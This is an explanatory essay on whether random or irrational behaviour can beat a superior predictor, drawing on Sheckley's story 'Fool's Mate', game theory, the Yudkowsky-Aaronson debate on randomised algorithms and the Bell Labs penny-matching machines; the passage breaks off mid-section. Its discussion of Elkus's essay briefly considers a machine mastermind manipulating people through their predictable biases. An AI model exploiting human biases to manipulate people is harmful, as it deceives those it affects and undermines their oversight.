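# Whether irrational or random behaviour can defeat a superintelligent predictor

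## The claim that irrationality beats a predictor, and what it could mean

A common idea in science fiction, and in some serious writing about artificial intelligence, is that a weaker mind can defeat a much stronger one by behaving irrationally. The argument is that the stronger mind wins because it is a predictor, an agent or machine that forecasts what another agent will do and can act on the forecast. Nobody can forecast a person whose actions follow no reason, so the stronger mind loses its advantage against such a person. In a broader version, the unpredictability of people, or of the world, limits what any intelligence can achieve. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, and decision theory, which studies how a single agent should choose, give exact results about parts of this claim. Other parts depend on evidence from psychology,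 physics and matches against game-playing programs.

Robert Sheckley's short story *Fool's Mate* (*Astounding Science Fiction*, March 1953) is a clear early example. Two space fleets have faced each other for almost a year without a major engagement. Each follows the advice of computers called Configuration-Probability-Calculators, which treat the war as a chess game between two perfect players. The opening lines, reproduced on FictionDB's *Fool's Mate* page, give the premise: "even before the first move was made, the outcome of the game was determined". The computers calculate that the enemy has a slightly better position, but that whichever fleet attacks first will ruin its own formation and lose. Both sides have the same figures, so neither attacks. The crews are cracking under the strain, because one mistake in deployment would lose them the battle.

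Richard Ellsner, whom the president has sent to find out why such an expensive war has stalled, refuses to accept this. He locks the senior officers out of the bridge and puts the fleet under Lieutenant Nielson, a gunnery officer who has gone mad. Nielson's orders are wild and suicidal. The enemy computer is programmed on the assumption that every opponent has a strategy. It searches for Nielson's, finds none, and keeps waiting for a pattern while he destroys its ships.

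Sheckley's officers raise the obvious objection that a calculator can allow for random moves as well as sensible ones. According to the *Fool's Mate* review at the site Schlock Value, the story's answer is that Nielson acts in a way that makes perfect sense to him and to nobody else, rather than at random. Rich Horton, in the Black Gate article *Astounding Science Fiction, February and March 1953*, called the idea cute but "not terribly believable".

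Sta-Hi Mooney, the hero of Rudy Rucker's novel *Software* (1982), is of the same type. His drug-fuelled, impulsive and incoherent thinking helps him survive machines that want to kill him. Adam Elkus makes the case outside fiction in *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (The New Atlantis, 2023). He argues that a machine mastermind would have to work through people, whose minds are "unpredictable, unknowable, and uncontrollable to some significant extent", but grants that this does not decisively refute the stories of AI catastrophe.

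### Four kinds of behaviour under one name

"Irrational" covers at least four kinds of behaviour here: random choice, habitual error, doing the opposite of the prediction, and acting against one's own interest on purpose. A predictor would deal with each differently.

Choosing randomly means using a coin, a die or something similar to decide. The aggressor in *Without a Thought* (Saberhagen, 1963) behaves this way. It is a vast automatic fortress that destroys life without predictable tactics, because its builders designed it as "a random factor". Random choice isn't irrational in itself, and a goalkeeper facing a penalty or a tax office deciding whom to audit may have good reasons to use it.

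When people call someone irrational in daily life, they usually mean that the person makes the same mistake whenever the same situation arises. Such habitual errors are easy to predict. A gambler who always bets on red after a run of black has a false belief about roulette wheels, and anyone who knows about that belief can predict his next bet. A man who sets out ten minutes late every morning defeats his own purposes, but his colleagues know when he will arrive. Habit can even make someone easier to predict than a perfectly rational person, who sometimes has several equally good options and may take any of them.

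This counts against part of Elkus's argument. He describes the familiar view that people are biased, partisan, emotional and easily misled, and complains that in catastrophe stories human unreason always helps the machine and never hinders it. But a manipulator can use a regular bias, so the stories are right about biases of that kind. The New Atlantis essay is more convincing about crowds. Governments have a poor record of forecasting how a whole public will react to a policy, as Elkus illustrates with masks during the Covid-19 pandemic. Those forecasters were human, though, and their record doesn't show how much of the difficulty would remain for a better one.

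Nielson, oddly, is like the gambler. If his orders make sense to him, some rule produces them, and an observer with enough examples could in principle learn it. Sheckley's story works only if the battle ends before anyone learns the rule.

A person can deliberately do the opposite of a prediction only if he learns or guesses what it is. Elkus imagines a machine that repeatedly concludes it has worked out how people collectively behave, only for them to do something different each time. But a predictor can prevent deliberate defiance by keeping its forecast private. For example, a mother who wants her contrary child to wear his coat can tell him to leave it off. Her forecast that he will put it on stays correct because she does not share it. She would be in a harder position if she had to tell him truthfully what she predicted. Contrarian devices, which are machines or people that learn the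 prediction made about them and do the opposite, raise a separate logical puzzle.

Deliberately acting against one's own interest has little to do with being unpredictable. Suppose everyone in the district knows that a shopkeeper would burn down his shop, and ruin himself, before he would pay a protection racket. That reputation may keep the gang away because the gang correctly predicts what he would do. Threats like this depend on successful prediction, so they would be less useful to a shopkeeper whose intentions nobody could guess.

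### Predictors, optimisers and strategies

Stories about superintelligence tend to merge two abilities, prediction and optimisation. An optimiser searches for the actions that best achieve its goal, and it may or may not need to predict an opponent. A goalkeeper who dives left because he has noticed that a striker favours the left is using a prediction. A car's navigation system searches for the fastest route and has no opponent. A program that plays noughts and crosses perfectly does have an opponent, but it doesn't need to predict their moves. Erratic play makes someone harder to predict, but it can't beat this program, which has a reply ready for every possible move and so never loses.

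In game theory, a game is zero-sum if whatever one player gains the other loses. Rock-paper-scissors for a dollar a round is zero-sum because the loser pays the winner, and nobody pays in a draw. The expected value of a choice is its average result, with each result weighted by its probability. A ticket that pays $10 one time in five and nothing otherwise has an expected value of $2, so it is a bad buy at $3, even though it sometimes wins.

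A pure strategy specifies one action for each situation, such as "always play rock". In a mixed strategy, the player chooses the action at random with set probabilities. For example, someone might roll a die out of sight and play rock on 1 or 2, paper on 3 or 4 and scissors on 5 or 6, which gives each move a probability of one third.

### Knowing the odds and knowing the draw

If a person decides by rolling dice, a predictor that "knows what he will do" may know either the odds or the draw. The odds are the probabilities with which he will take each action. The draw is the actual result of his roll, which the predictor would know before it acts. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) models this difference formally. Bob sends a robot to play for him, and Alice can pay a small fixed cost to analyse the robot beforehand.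 The paper calls the analysis mixed-strategy simulation if it gives her the odds and pure-strategy simulation if it gives her the draw.

Their simplest illustration is rock-paper-scissors. Bob sends a machine called Uniform-bot, which uses an internal random number generator to play each move a third of the time. Alice analyses it and learns the odds: one third, one third, one third. The information is useless to her. Whatever she plays, she wins a third of the rounds, loses a third and draws a third, so at a dollar a round her expected value is

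(1/3 × 1) + (1/3 × 0) + (1/3 × −1) = 0.

Alice would have done as well without looking. If she instead learns the draw, she knows when rock is coming, plays paper, and wins a dollar every round. Uniform-bot is equally random in both cases, but its randomness protects Bob completely against the weaker kind of knowledge and not at all against knowledge of the draw. Kovařík and colleagues note that if Bob were certain Alice would learn the draw, he might as well send a robot that doesn't randomise.

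The timing of the draw also matters. Suppose Bob owns three simpler machines, Rock-bot, Paper-bot and Scissors-bot, each of which can only play the move in its name, and he picks one at random before Alice does her analysis. Each move still has a one-in-three chance overall, but the draw is over by the time Alice examines the machine, so she can learn the exact move from either sort of simulation. Rock-bot is also an example of habitual error. It plays badly because it always plays rock, and Alice can predict all its moves after examining it once.

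It would be wrong to conclude that the odds are always useless. They are useless against Uniform-bot because its three probabilities are equal and the game is symmetrical. In a lending game from the same paper they can guide Alice well, provided that Bob chose his robot with no thought of what she might learn about it. Alice can lend Bob's robot $100,000 or walk away. If the robot cooperates, each side makes $20,000; if it defects, it keeps her money. The game is not zero-sum, since both sides can profit together. Take a robot that cooperates nine times in ten. Lending to it has an expected value for Alice of

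0.9 × $20,000 − 0.1 × $100,000 = $8,000,

so a lender who knows the odds should lend. At eight times in ten the same sum comes to −$4,000 and she should walk away. The break-even point is five in six.

Alice would do better still if she knew the outcome of the robot's random draw in advance. She would lend to the nine-in-ten robot only when it was going to cooperate, and would average $18,000 before paying for the analysis. Without that knowledge she averages $8,000, so the robot's randomness costs her $10,000.

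These sums assume that the robot is fixed. If Bob expects Alice to look at the odds, he will send a worse robot, one that cooperates only five times in six, which is just often enough that she doesn't lose by lending on average. Her expected gain is then zero, so she has no reason to pay for the analysis. Kovařík and colleagues conclude that learning the odds is useless in this game once Bob can adapt, because the only stable outcome is that Alice walks away, as she would if no analysis were possible. If she can learn the draw itself, there is a stable outcome that is better for both of them.

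How often anyone can know the outcome of a random draw is an empirical question. According to the paper, perfect prediction is often unrealistic, partly because a robot may have a source of randomness that the other side cannot predict.

### Three questions

Whenever a weaker side tries to escape by being unpredictable, we can ask whether the prediction fails, whether that failure helps the weaker side, and how much of its advantage the stronger side loses.

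People who tell these stories tend to settle whether the prediction fails and then assume that the failure helps the unpredictable side, but it can hurt that side instead. A beginner at noughts and crosses who places his marks by rolling a die makes his moves impossible to forecast. A perfect program still never loses to him, and it beats him more often than it would if he paid attention.

Where the failure does help, the amount varies. Winning at rock-paper-scissors depends entirely on guessing the other player's move, so Uniform-bot reduces the winnings of an Alice who knows only the odds from a dollar a round to nothing. She still makes a profit against a fixed nine-in-ten robot in the lending game, though it falls from $18,000 to $8,000. A football team that takes its penalties at random prevents the opposing goalkeeper from predicting its shots, but this doesn't make a slow team faster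 or improve a weak midfield.

### What Sheckley's story needs

The calculators in "Fool's Mate" predict that any fleet that attacks first will lose to a good defence. Taken literally, that includes a mad attack like Nielson's, and the defender would not need to understand the reasons for it. Ellsner's plan can work only if the calculators had checked only the attacks a competent commander might try. The story then rests on three premises: the enemy relies on forecasting particular moves, erratic moves do little harm to the side making them, and the enemy has no reply that works against every move.

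The enemy relies on forecasts because Sheckley wrote its program that way. Nielson's opponent is a computer that will not act until it finds a strategy, and its ships are destroyed while it searches. A computer that fired on whatever came within range would not have needed to predict Nielson. So even in the story, the failed prediction causes only part of the damage. The rest comes from the computer's rule for what to do when a prediction fails, which any sensible designer would have written differently.

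The title *Fool's Mate* points to the losses that erratic moves can bring, but the plot hardly mentions them. In chess, fool's mate is the quickest checkmate: White pushes two pawns badly and loses on Black's second move. Strong players don't expect those moves from White, but they know how to punish them. The story's reviewer at Schlock Value says that he plays chess with no strategy, that this drives real players mad, and that he sometimes wins and sometimes loses badly. The right measure of such play is its expected value. Suppose a mad order destroys five enemy ships one time in ten and loses one of Nielson's own the other nine times. Each order then averages 0.1 × 5 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.4 ships, and a fleet that keeps this up will run out of ships despite some spectacular successes. Ellsner's gamble needs better odds or payoffs than these, and Sheckley supplies them by having the enemy stop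 fighting back.

Whether the enemy has a sound reply to everything depends on what kind of game the war is. The story compares it to chess, where both players see the whole board and take turns. Noughts and crosses is a small game of the same kind, and a perfect player has a safe answer to any move in it, rational or not. In rock-paper-scissors, the players move at the same moment and every move loses to some other move, so no pure strategy is safe. A mixed strategy can be safe on average. Game theorists use "the value of the game" to mean the average result that each side of a zero-sum game can guarantee, whatever the other does.

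## Rock-paper-scissors against a player who knows your method

In 1928 John von Neumann proved that every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many pure strategies has a value if both players may use mixed strategies. His minimax theorem also implies that if you play an optimal mixed strategy, an opponent who knows your odds can't push your expected payoff below that value.

Suppose that you win the amount aᵢⱼ when you play your pure strategy i and the opponent plays their pure strategy j. (The amount is negative if you lose.) You play strategy i with probability pᵢ, the opponent plays strategy j with probability qⱼ, and neither of you knows the other's draw. Your average result is

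E(p, q) = Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ aᵢⱼ qⱼ.

In words, you multiply each possible result by the probability of that pair of strategies and add everything up. The theorem is

max over p of [min over q of E(p, q)] = min over q of [max over p of E(p, q)] = v,

where v is the value of the game. On the left-hand side you announce your odds, the opponent picks the reply that hurts you most, and you have chosen the odds that make this reply as mild as possible. On the right-hand side the opponent announces first and you reply. The two sides are equal, so a player with the right odds loses nothing by announcing them.

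In rock-paper-scissors with pure strategies, the player who goes second has an advantage. When the stake is a dollar a round, a player who has to announce a definite move first loses a dollar to the opponent who hears it. Mixed strategies remove this advantage.

To see why, suppose that you play each move a third of the time, as Uniform-bot did, while the opponent plays rock with probability r, paper with probability s and scissors with probability t. You average zero against each of the three moves, so your overall average is

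r × 0 + s × 0 + t × 0 = 0.

Even a genius with a complete record of your past games can only change r, s and t, and each of these multiplies zero. Your opponent can protect themselves in the same way, so neither of you can guarantee an expected score above zero, which is the value of the game.

The formula multiplies your probabilities by the opponent's, which is correct only if their move doesn't depend on the move you randomly draw. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover an opponent who knows your move before choosing their own.

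Equal odds are safe but earn nothing, even against Rock-bot, which a player who noticed its habit could beat every time.

### A game in which a fair coin is a bad choice

Being as unpredictable as possible works in rock-paper-scissors because the three moves are interchangeable, but it can be a poor strategy in the many games where some choices are worse than others.

In one game, you hide at Left or Right and a predictor guesses where you are. If it guesses correctly, you lose 1 at Left and 3 at Right. If it guesses wrong, you lose nothing. If you choose Left with probability p, you lose p on average when the predictor guesses Left, and 3(1 − p) when it guesses Right. A predictor that knows p makes whichever guess gives you the larger average loss.

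| How you choose | Average loss if the guess is Left | Average loss if the guess is Right | Average loss to a predictor that knows the odds | Average loss to a predictor that knows the draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Left | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Fair coin | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Left with probability 3/4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Always Right | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The best odds make your expected loss the same whichever side the predictor guesses. Setting p = 3(1 − p) gives p = 3/4 and an expected loss of 0.75. You can't improve on that against a predictor that plays well. If it guesses Left three times in four, you lose on average 0.75 × 1 by choosing Left and 0.25 × 3 by choosing Right, which is 0.75 either way.

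A fair coin is the least predictable way to choose between two places, but here you lose twice as much on average with it as with the best strategy. It even does worse than always hiding at Left, where the predictor finds you every time. Random hiding beats always hiding at Left only if you choose Left more than two-thirds of the time. Someone who hides on impulse, as Sheckley's mad officer might, has no particular reason to choose Left that often.

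The predictor's accuracy is a poor guide to how much you lose. If it always guesses Left, it is right on 75% of rounds against the three-quarters player and only 50% against the coin-tosser. But the coin-tosser plays Right more often, which makes Right a more profitable guess, and so loses more when the predictor guesses Right.

If the predictor knows the result of your random draw, you should always stay at Left, because you lose 3 on every visit to Right instead of 1. If the draw is secret, the best random strategy reduces your average loss from 1 to 0.75, so the predictor still wins three-quarters of what it would win against the best pure strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, a secret draw removes the predictor's whole advantage.

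### Yudkowsky's case against noise

In *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) considers rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who is smarter than you and knows exactly how you choose. Such an opponent beats any method they can predict, so you should play randomly. If the moves are numbered 1 to 3, the same series 1, 2, 1, 3 is then good if it comes from quantum noise and bad if it comes from a deterministic rule.

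Yudkowsky's main point is that the random player isn't playing cleverly. On average it wins no more than a third of the rounds and loses at least a third. It does better than the alternatives only because they do so badly. The opponent is assumed to outthink the player whatever the player tries, so the best the player can do is keep the opponent from benefiting from its intelligence. He adds that in practice a player in that position is "just screwed".

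His advice is to avoid any regularity that the enemy can exploit, which still allows regularities that the enemy can't exploit. The best strategy in the hiding game clearly favours Left, but a predictor that knows this still can't win more than 0.75. Answering a reader in *Lawful Uncertainty*, Yudkowsky (2008) gave a rule that fits both games: use a source your opponent can't predict, and draw from it with the probabilities that game theory prescribes.

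He treats contests of this kind as an exception to his wider thesis that randomness by itself never finds a better answer. That thesis seems to conflict with everyday engineering. Icard's *Why Be Random?* notes that engineers routinely add random noise to otherwise deterministic programs, and that the programs often improve.

*Worse Than Random* (Yudkowsky, 2008) explains such improvements with a combination lock that has four positions and 20 possible numbers for each, which gives 160,000 combinations. Suppose a program keeps trying 0-0-0-0 even though it fails every time. Random guessing is better and takes 160,000 tries on average. But we know it is better only because we know that the combination stays the same, and anyone who knows that can instead try each combination once, in order. This takes about 80,000 tries on average and at most 160,000. Randomness helped because the original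 program was doing worse than random, and the knowledge that showed this also makes a better method possible.

He makes a similar point about noise in machine learning. A program reads a hundred cards, 70 blue and 30 red, and estimates the chance of blue at 90% because it gives each card too much weight. Its programmer shuffles in extra cards, half of them blue, until the estimate falls to 70%. The estimate is now right, but only because one error offsets another. If the real cards came in a repeating order, the program might now fail to detect it. Giving each card less weight would correct the estimate without spoiling the data.

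In *Lawful Uncertainty* the mistake is a human one. Yudkowsky takes from the psychologist Robyn Dawes an account of experiments in which people had to predict the colour of the next card, with 70% of the cards blue and the order completely random. Predicting blue every time is right on 70% of trials. People tended instead to predict blue about 70% of the time and red about 30%, which is right on only

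(0.7 × 0.7) + (0.3 × 0.3) = 58%

of trials. Payment didn't cure them. In one experiment, people who received a nickel for each correct answer over a thousand trials predicted the commoner event 76% of the time. With 70% blue cards, that would earn about $30 instead of the $35 for always saying blue.

The same arithmetic tells a predictor how to deal with a partly random person. Suppose a man leaves home by the front door on 70% of days and by the back door on the rest, at random. Someone who wants to catch him should watch the front door every day. The man's randomness limits the watcher to 70%, but there is no reason for the watcher to become random as well, and copying his odds would reduce the catch to 58%. (If the man knew about the watcher and changed his habits, they would be playing a hiding game.)

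Yudkowsky quotes the physicist E. T. Jaynes in support of his view in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*. Jaynes thought that, as a general principle, every randomised method has a non-randomised alternative that "delivers better performance but requires more thought".

In a comment on *Lawful Uncertainty*, a reader called Nominull argued that some definite method is always at least as good as a random one. This is weaker than Jaynes's claim that the definite method is strictly better. A random method is a mixture of definite methods. If method k gives an expected result uₖ and you use it with probability pₖ, your average is Σₖ pₖuₖ, which can't be larger than the largest uₖ. For example, if you toss a coin to choose between a method that averages 6 and one that averages 10, you average 8, but you would average 10 by always using the second. The argument doesn't help anyone find that definite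 method.

Nominull also stated that the argument fails if the world responds to your method other than through what you actually do. In the hiding game, choosing Left has no fixed expected loss, because the loss depends on the predictor's guess, which depends on your odds. If the predictor instead guesses Left three times in four whatever you do, always choosing Left loses 0.75 on average, the same as the best mixture, so randomising helps only if the predictor would exploit a fixed choice.

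### An algorithm that seems to gain from randomness

Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth's weighted majority algorithm looks like a counterexample to Yudkowsky's thesis, because randomising provably improves its guarantee. Avrim Blum's survey *On-Line Algorithms in Machine Learning* (1998) presents it as a way to forecast rain from n experts, who each predict yes or no every day. The experts may all be bad, and the aim is to do nearly as well as whichever turns out to be best.

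Every expert starts with a weight of 1. Each day the algorithm adds up the weights of the experts who predict rain and of those who predict a dry day, and predicts the outcome with the larger total. Once the weather is known, it halves the weight of every expert who was wrong. The randomised version updates the weights in the same way, but predicts each outcome with a probability equal to its share of the total weight. If three-quarters of the weight is on rain, the voting version always predicts rain, while the randomised version predicts it with probability 75%.

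Let m be the number of mistakes the best expert makes, and M the number the algorithm makes. For the voting version, each mistake means that at least half of the total weight was on the wrong side. Halving that part removes at least a quarter of the total. The total starts at n, so after M mistakes it is no more than n(3/4)^M. The best expert alone still has a weight of (1/2)^m, and the total can't be smaller than that. Therefore

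(1/2)^m ≤ n(3/4)^M,

and taking logarithms gives

M ≤ 2.41(m + log₂ n).

For the randomised version, let F be the fraction of the weight on the wrong side on a given day. F is also the probability that the algorithm makes a mistake that day, so the expected number of mistakes is the sum of all the daily F's. Each day's halving multiplies the total weight by 1 − F/2, and so

(1/2)^m ≤ n(1 − F₁/2)(1 − F₂/2)(1 − F₃/2)…

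Now take natural logarithms and use the fact that −ln(1 − x) is never less than x. Half the sum of the F's is then at most m ln 2 + ln n, which means that

M ≤ 1.39m + 2 ln n,

where M is now an expected number. With 16 experts, the best of whom makes 20 mistakes, the voting version makes no more than 2.41 × (20 + 4) ≈ 57.8 mistakes, and the randomised version expects no more than 27.7 + 5.5 ≈ 33.3.

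Randomising helps on days when the experts are almost evenly split. If 51% of the weight is on the wrong side, the voting version makes one mistake and the randomised version makes 0.51 on average, while the weights change by the same amount in both. Blum says that randomising "dilutes the worst case". The randomised version does worse on days when only 10% of the weight is wrong, because it still makes 0.1 mistakes on average and the voting version makes none.

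Yudkowsky points out that randomising doesn't help the algorithm learn. The experts' weights depend only on the weather and on what the experts said, so they would change in the same way whatever the algorithm predicted.

He uses a thought experiment to show that the better guarantee depends on keeping the random digits secret. A quantum device generates a string of random digits, and two copies are made. The algorithm uses one copy for its random choices, and an intelligent adversary who controls the weather receives the other. The algorithm makes the same forecasts as before, from the same source, but the proof no longer works. The adversary can now see which way each forecast will go and send the opposite weather, so F is no longer the probability of a mistake.

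According to a commenter on *Can noise have power?*, a 2014 LessWrong discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, one entry in the first computer rock-paper-scissors competition cheated by working out the internal state of the random number generator. It could then play the move that would beat the generator's next throw.

Yudkowsky drew a testable prediction from his argument. On most real problems nobody is arranging the data to cause mistakes, so the voting version should do better than the randomised one, provided that some of the experts are better than chance. A small case shows why. Suppose three experts with equal weights are each right on 70% of days, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are, with probability

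0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78.4%.

The randomised version in effect picks one of the three at random, and is right 70% of the time.

### Whether the two guarantees can be compared

Yudkowsky also objected that 57.8 and 33.3 are both upper limits. If one runner takes at most an hour and another at most half an hour, we don't know which is faster, because both might take ten minutes. A better proof for the voting version might eliminate the difference.

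He is right about the logic, but in this case a simple argument shows that part of the difference is real. Suppose one expert always predicts rain, another always predicts a dry day, and the other 14 each copy one of them. Anyone who knows a deterministic forecasting method can work out its next forecast, so an adversary who controls the weather can make any such method wrong every day, which is 41 mistakes in 41 days. Exactly one of the first two experts is wrong each day, so one of them has made at most 20 mistakes, and in that case the randomised version averages no more than 33.3. Someone who ignored the experts and tossed a coin would average 20.5, and the adversary couldn't change that without seeing the coin.

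The example also shows that no deterministic method can guarantee fewer than about twice as many mistakes as the best expert. Hung Q. Ngo points out, in lecture notes from the State University of New York at Buffalo, that if the best expert is wrong a quarter of the time, the voting version's guarantee is no better than random guessing. Randomising avoids this. Blum gives an adjusted version whose expected number of mistakes is at most m + ln n plus a term that grows like the square root of m ln n, so over a long run it makes hardly any more mistakes than the best expert.

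### When to plan for the worst case

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, disputed the thesis with Yudkowsky in 2008, and *Can noise have power?* discussed their exchange. Aaronson accepted that randomness never helps on average if you fix the probabilities of the problems you will face, but argued that it can help in the worst case, where you want a guarantee for every possible problem.

In one of his examples, 250 of 1,000 boxes contain a coin. The coins are either all in the left-hand 500 boxes or all in the right-hand 500, and you have to find out which. If you open boxes in a fixed order, someone who knows the order can arrange for the first 250 to be empty, so you may need to open at least 251. If you open boxes at random, each has a one-in-four chance of containing a coin, and the first coin you find tells you the answer. You need to open about four boxes on average, however the coins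 are arranged, and this would still be true with a million boxes if a quarter of them contained coins.

Jaynes's principle holds here too if nobody is trying to mislead you. When chance alone has placed the coins within their half, alternating between boxes on the left and right takes about three and a half boxes on average, half a box fewer than opening them at random. Against an enemy, alternating can take hundreds more boxes than random opening.

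Yudkowsky replied that he didn't dispute the mathematics but objected to the phrase "in the worst case", which he thought hid a strange assumption. He preferred to say that the environment is a hostile superintelligence able to read "all of your mind except bits designated 'random'".

But a fixed method can run into its worst case even when no opponent is trying to cause it. Quicksort, a standard sorting program, picks one item, moves the smaller items before it and the larger ones after it, and does the same with each part. For a million items, this takes roughly 25 million comparisons on average. If the program always picks the first item, it needs about 500 billion when the list is already in order. Such lists are common because people often sort things that are already partly sorted. Picking items at random makes the slow case extremely unlikely for every list.

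Yudkowsky's general answer is that once you know a method is stupid, you can deliberately avoid the stupidity, for example by picking an item from the middle. That works until someone looks for the new rule's weakness. Another commenter on *Can noise have power?* mentions lists designed to slow down versions of quicksort that use a more careful fixed rule. An attacker can use such a list to jam a computer. Someone writing a sorting program usually doesn't know who will use it or on what data, so they have no reliable probabilities to plan with. A reader of a 2012 rerun of *Worse Than Random* described a random choice well, as roughly one that is independent of whatever might interact with it, and added that the more hostile the surroundings, the harder it is to get that independence any other way.

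*Which is the Larger Number?* (Gnedin, 2012) gives a version of a number puzzle that shows how small a guaranteed gain can be. Bob writes two different numbers on two cards and shuffles them. Alice looks at one card and says whether its number is the larger. She wins a pound if she is right and loses a pound if she is wrong. If Alice follows a fixed rule, Bob can hold her to a 50% chance of being right. Her rule must give the same answer for two of the numbers 1, 2 and 3, and he writes those two.

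Alice can do better by drawing a secret threshold from the bell curve and saying "larger" if her number is above it. If the threshold falls between Bob's numbers, she is certain to be right, and otherwise she is right half the time. Her chance of winning is therefore

1/2 + 1/2 × (probability that the threshold falls between the numbers),

which is more than a half for every pair Bob can write. Against 0 and 1, with a standard bell curve, it is about 67%. If Bob knows her method he can write 10 and 11, and her advantage almost vanishes, though it never reaches zero.

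*Deterministic strategies can be suboptimal*, a LessWrong post from 2022, poses the same puzzle with an opponent called ROB, who steals your algorithm before choosing his numbers. One commenter said Yudkowsky believes the opposite of the post's conclusion. Another replied that ROB effectively moves second, so the puzzle is one of the adversarial contests Yudkowsky had exempted. If ROB also knew the threshold, he would write two numbers above it and the advantage would disappear.

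Yudkowsky made a second exemption, for cases where using everything you know would take more computing than it saves. This is a large concession, because Nominull's argument proves that a good definite method exists, but nobody may know an efficient way to find it, as a commenter on *Can noise have power?* points out. Computer scientists don't know whether every problem that a randomised program can solve quickly also has a quick deterministic solution. Most specialists expect that it does, but they have no proof.

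Some researchers are trying to do the extra thinking that Jaynes had in mind. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes an attempt to estimate a neural network's average output from an explanation of its structure, instead of running it on random inputs. The researchers expect to beat random sampling on the networks that people train in practice, but they hope only to match it on arbitrary networks.

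Both sides agree that you never need to randomise if you know the probabilities of what you will face and they don't depend on your method, although finding the best deterministic method may be impractical. They also agree that randomising can guarantee a result that no deterministic method can when an opponent knows your method but not your random draw, and that this guarantee is lost if the opponent also knows the draw. They disagree about how often it makes sense to prepare for an opponent who knows the method but not the draw.

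Opponents who can predict a player's moves are more common than Yudkowsky's talk of superintelligence suggests. An observant friend who keeps winning at rock-paper-scissors is one, and the player can stop losing on average by choosing each move with a die roll the friend can't see.

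## People who try to be random, and the machines that guess them

Characters in stories usually try to be unpredictable in their heads, without using dice. In the 1950s, engineers at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, began to test how well people can do this.

They used matching pennies, a simpler game than rock-paper-scissors. Two players each secretly choose heads or tails. One player, the matcher, wins a dollar from the other if the choices match and pays the other a dollar if they differ. The value of the game is zero, and the equilibrium strategy for both players is to toss a fair coin every round.

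Suppose that the matcher guesses right 60% of the time. Over 100 rounds the matcher wins $60 and loses $40, and so finishes $20 ahead. A matcher who guesses right with probability q earns an average of

100 × (q − (1 − q)) = 100 × (2q − 1)

dollars over 100 rounds. That is $10 at 55%, $40 at 70%, and $100 for a predictor that knows the draw. One match proves little, because someone with no skill at all gets 60 or more guesses right in about one match in 35.

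### Two guessing machines at Bell Labs

David Hagelbarger built the first machine, SEER, out of telephone relays. In *SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot*, he presented it as a step towards computers that adjust to a changing environment, which he thought the telephone industry could use. In *On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines* (2020), Breazu, Volovici and colleagues describe how SEER worked and rebuild it in software.

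SEER played as the matcher. It classified each round by whether it had won or lost the round before last, whether it had then repeated or changed its own choice, and whether it had won or lost the last round. This gave eight possible situations, and SEER kept a counter from −3 to +3 for each. When a situation came up, the machine added one to that situation's counter if repeating the previous choice would have won the round, and subtracted one if changing would have won. The limits at ±3 kept old habits from affecting the counters for long.

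For each situation, SEER also recorded whether it had won or lost the last two times. If it had won both, it followed the counter. If it had won one, it followed the counter with odds of three to one. If it had lost both, it chose at random.

A visitor might tend to switch sides after SEER has correctly guessed the same side twice in a row. Each time he switches, SEER's counter for that situation ("won, repeated, won") falls by one. Soon SEER predicts the switch, so its third guess is also correct.

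Hagelbarger counted 5,218 wins and 4,577 losses for SEER against human players, a success rate of 53.3%. At a dollar a round, SEER would win about $6.50 per hundred rounds. The edge is small, but the chance of doing so well by luck over that many rounds is less than one in ten billion.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, then built a simpler machine with about half as many relays. Boing Boing's *Can you beat this mind reading machine invented in 1953* (2023) reproduces the rules from his memo. Shannon also used eight situations but defined them by the player's results and choices, for example "the player loses, plays differently, and wins". For each situation, the machine stored whether the player had next repeated his choice or changed it on the last two occasions. If he had done the same both times, the machine predicted that he would do so again. Otherwise it guessed at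 random. Two bits for each of eight situations make 16 bits of memory, which matches the figure in the South China Morning Post's review of a book by William Poundstone.

Shannon wrote in a memo, quoted in LiteratePrograms' *Mind reading machine (AWK)*, that the machine is "aimed more nearly at Poe's method of play than von Neumann's". Von Neumann's method is to choose by tossing a coin. In Edgar Allan Poe's story *The Purloined Letter*, a schoolboy wins all the marbles in his school at a similar game by judging how cunning each opponent is. Cognitive hierarchy theory is a modern version of Poe's method that sorts players by how many steps of "he thinks that I think" they work through. *Beating humans in a penny-matching game by leveraging cognitive hierarchy theory* (2019) describes a program that plays Shannon's game using this theory and keeps revising its model of the human player.

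Poundstone says in Mother Jones' *How Understanding Randomness Will Give You Mind-Reading Powers* (2014) that the machine beat everyone who tried it except Shannon himself. Under its rules, someone with a good enough memory could win. Suppose a player has twice repeated his choice in a certain situation. The third time, the machine predicts that he will repeat it, so he changes and is certain to win. The machine's record for that situation is now mixed, so it guesses at random the next time. He changes again and has an even chance of winning. The record now shows two changes, so the next time he repeats his choice and is certain to win. He wins on every second visit to each situation and on about half of the others, which makes 75% of all rounds, or a net gain of $50 per hundred rounds.

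A predictor that acts on its forecasts by a fixed rule is predictable to anyone who knows the rule and can apply it quickly enough. But unlike Sheckley's calculators, both machines responded sensibly to an opponent without a pattern. They kept playing at random, which loses nothing on average.

The engineers at Bell Labs argued about which machine was better, and built a third one to referee a match. Shannon's smaller machine beat SEER by about 55 to 45 over several thousand games. Breazu and colleagues got a similar result when they ran software versions of the two machines against each other in ten matches of 200 rounds. SEER led three of the matches after 50 rounds, but Shannon's machine won all ten, by an average of 112.8 to 87.2. Shannon's machine could learn SEER's patterns even though they came from relays rather than a brain.

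### What a longer memory adds

Scott Aaronson, who argued with Yudkowsky about randomised algorithms, wrote a guessing program for a class he taught at Berkeley. According to his book *Quantum Computing since Democritus* (2013), the user types the letters f and d as randomly as possible, and the program tries to predict each key before the user presses it. The program counts which keys have followed each run of, say, five keys (there are 2⁵ = 32 possible runs). If the user has just typed f, d, f, f, d, and f followed that run four of the last five times, the program predicts f.

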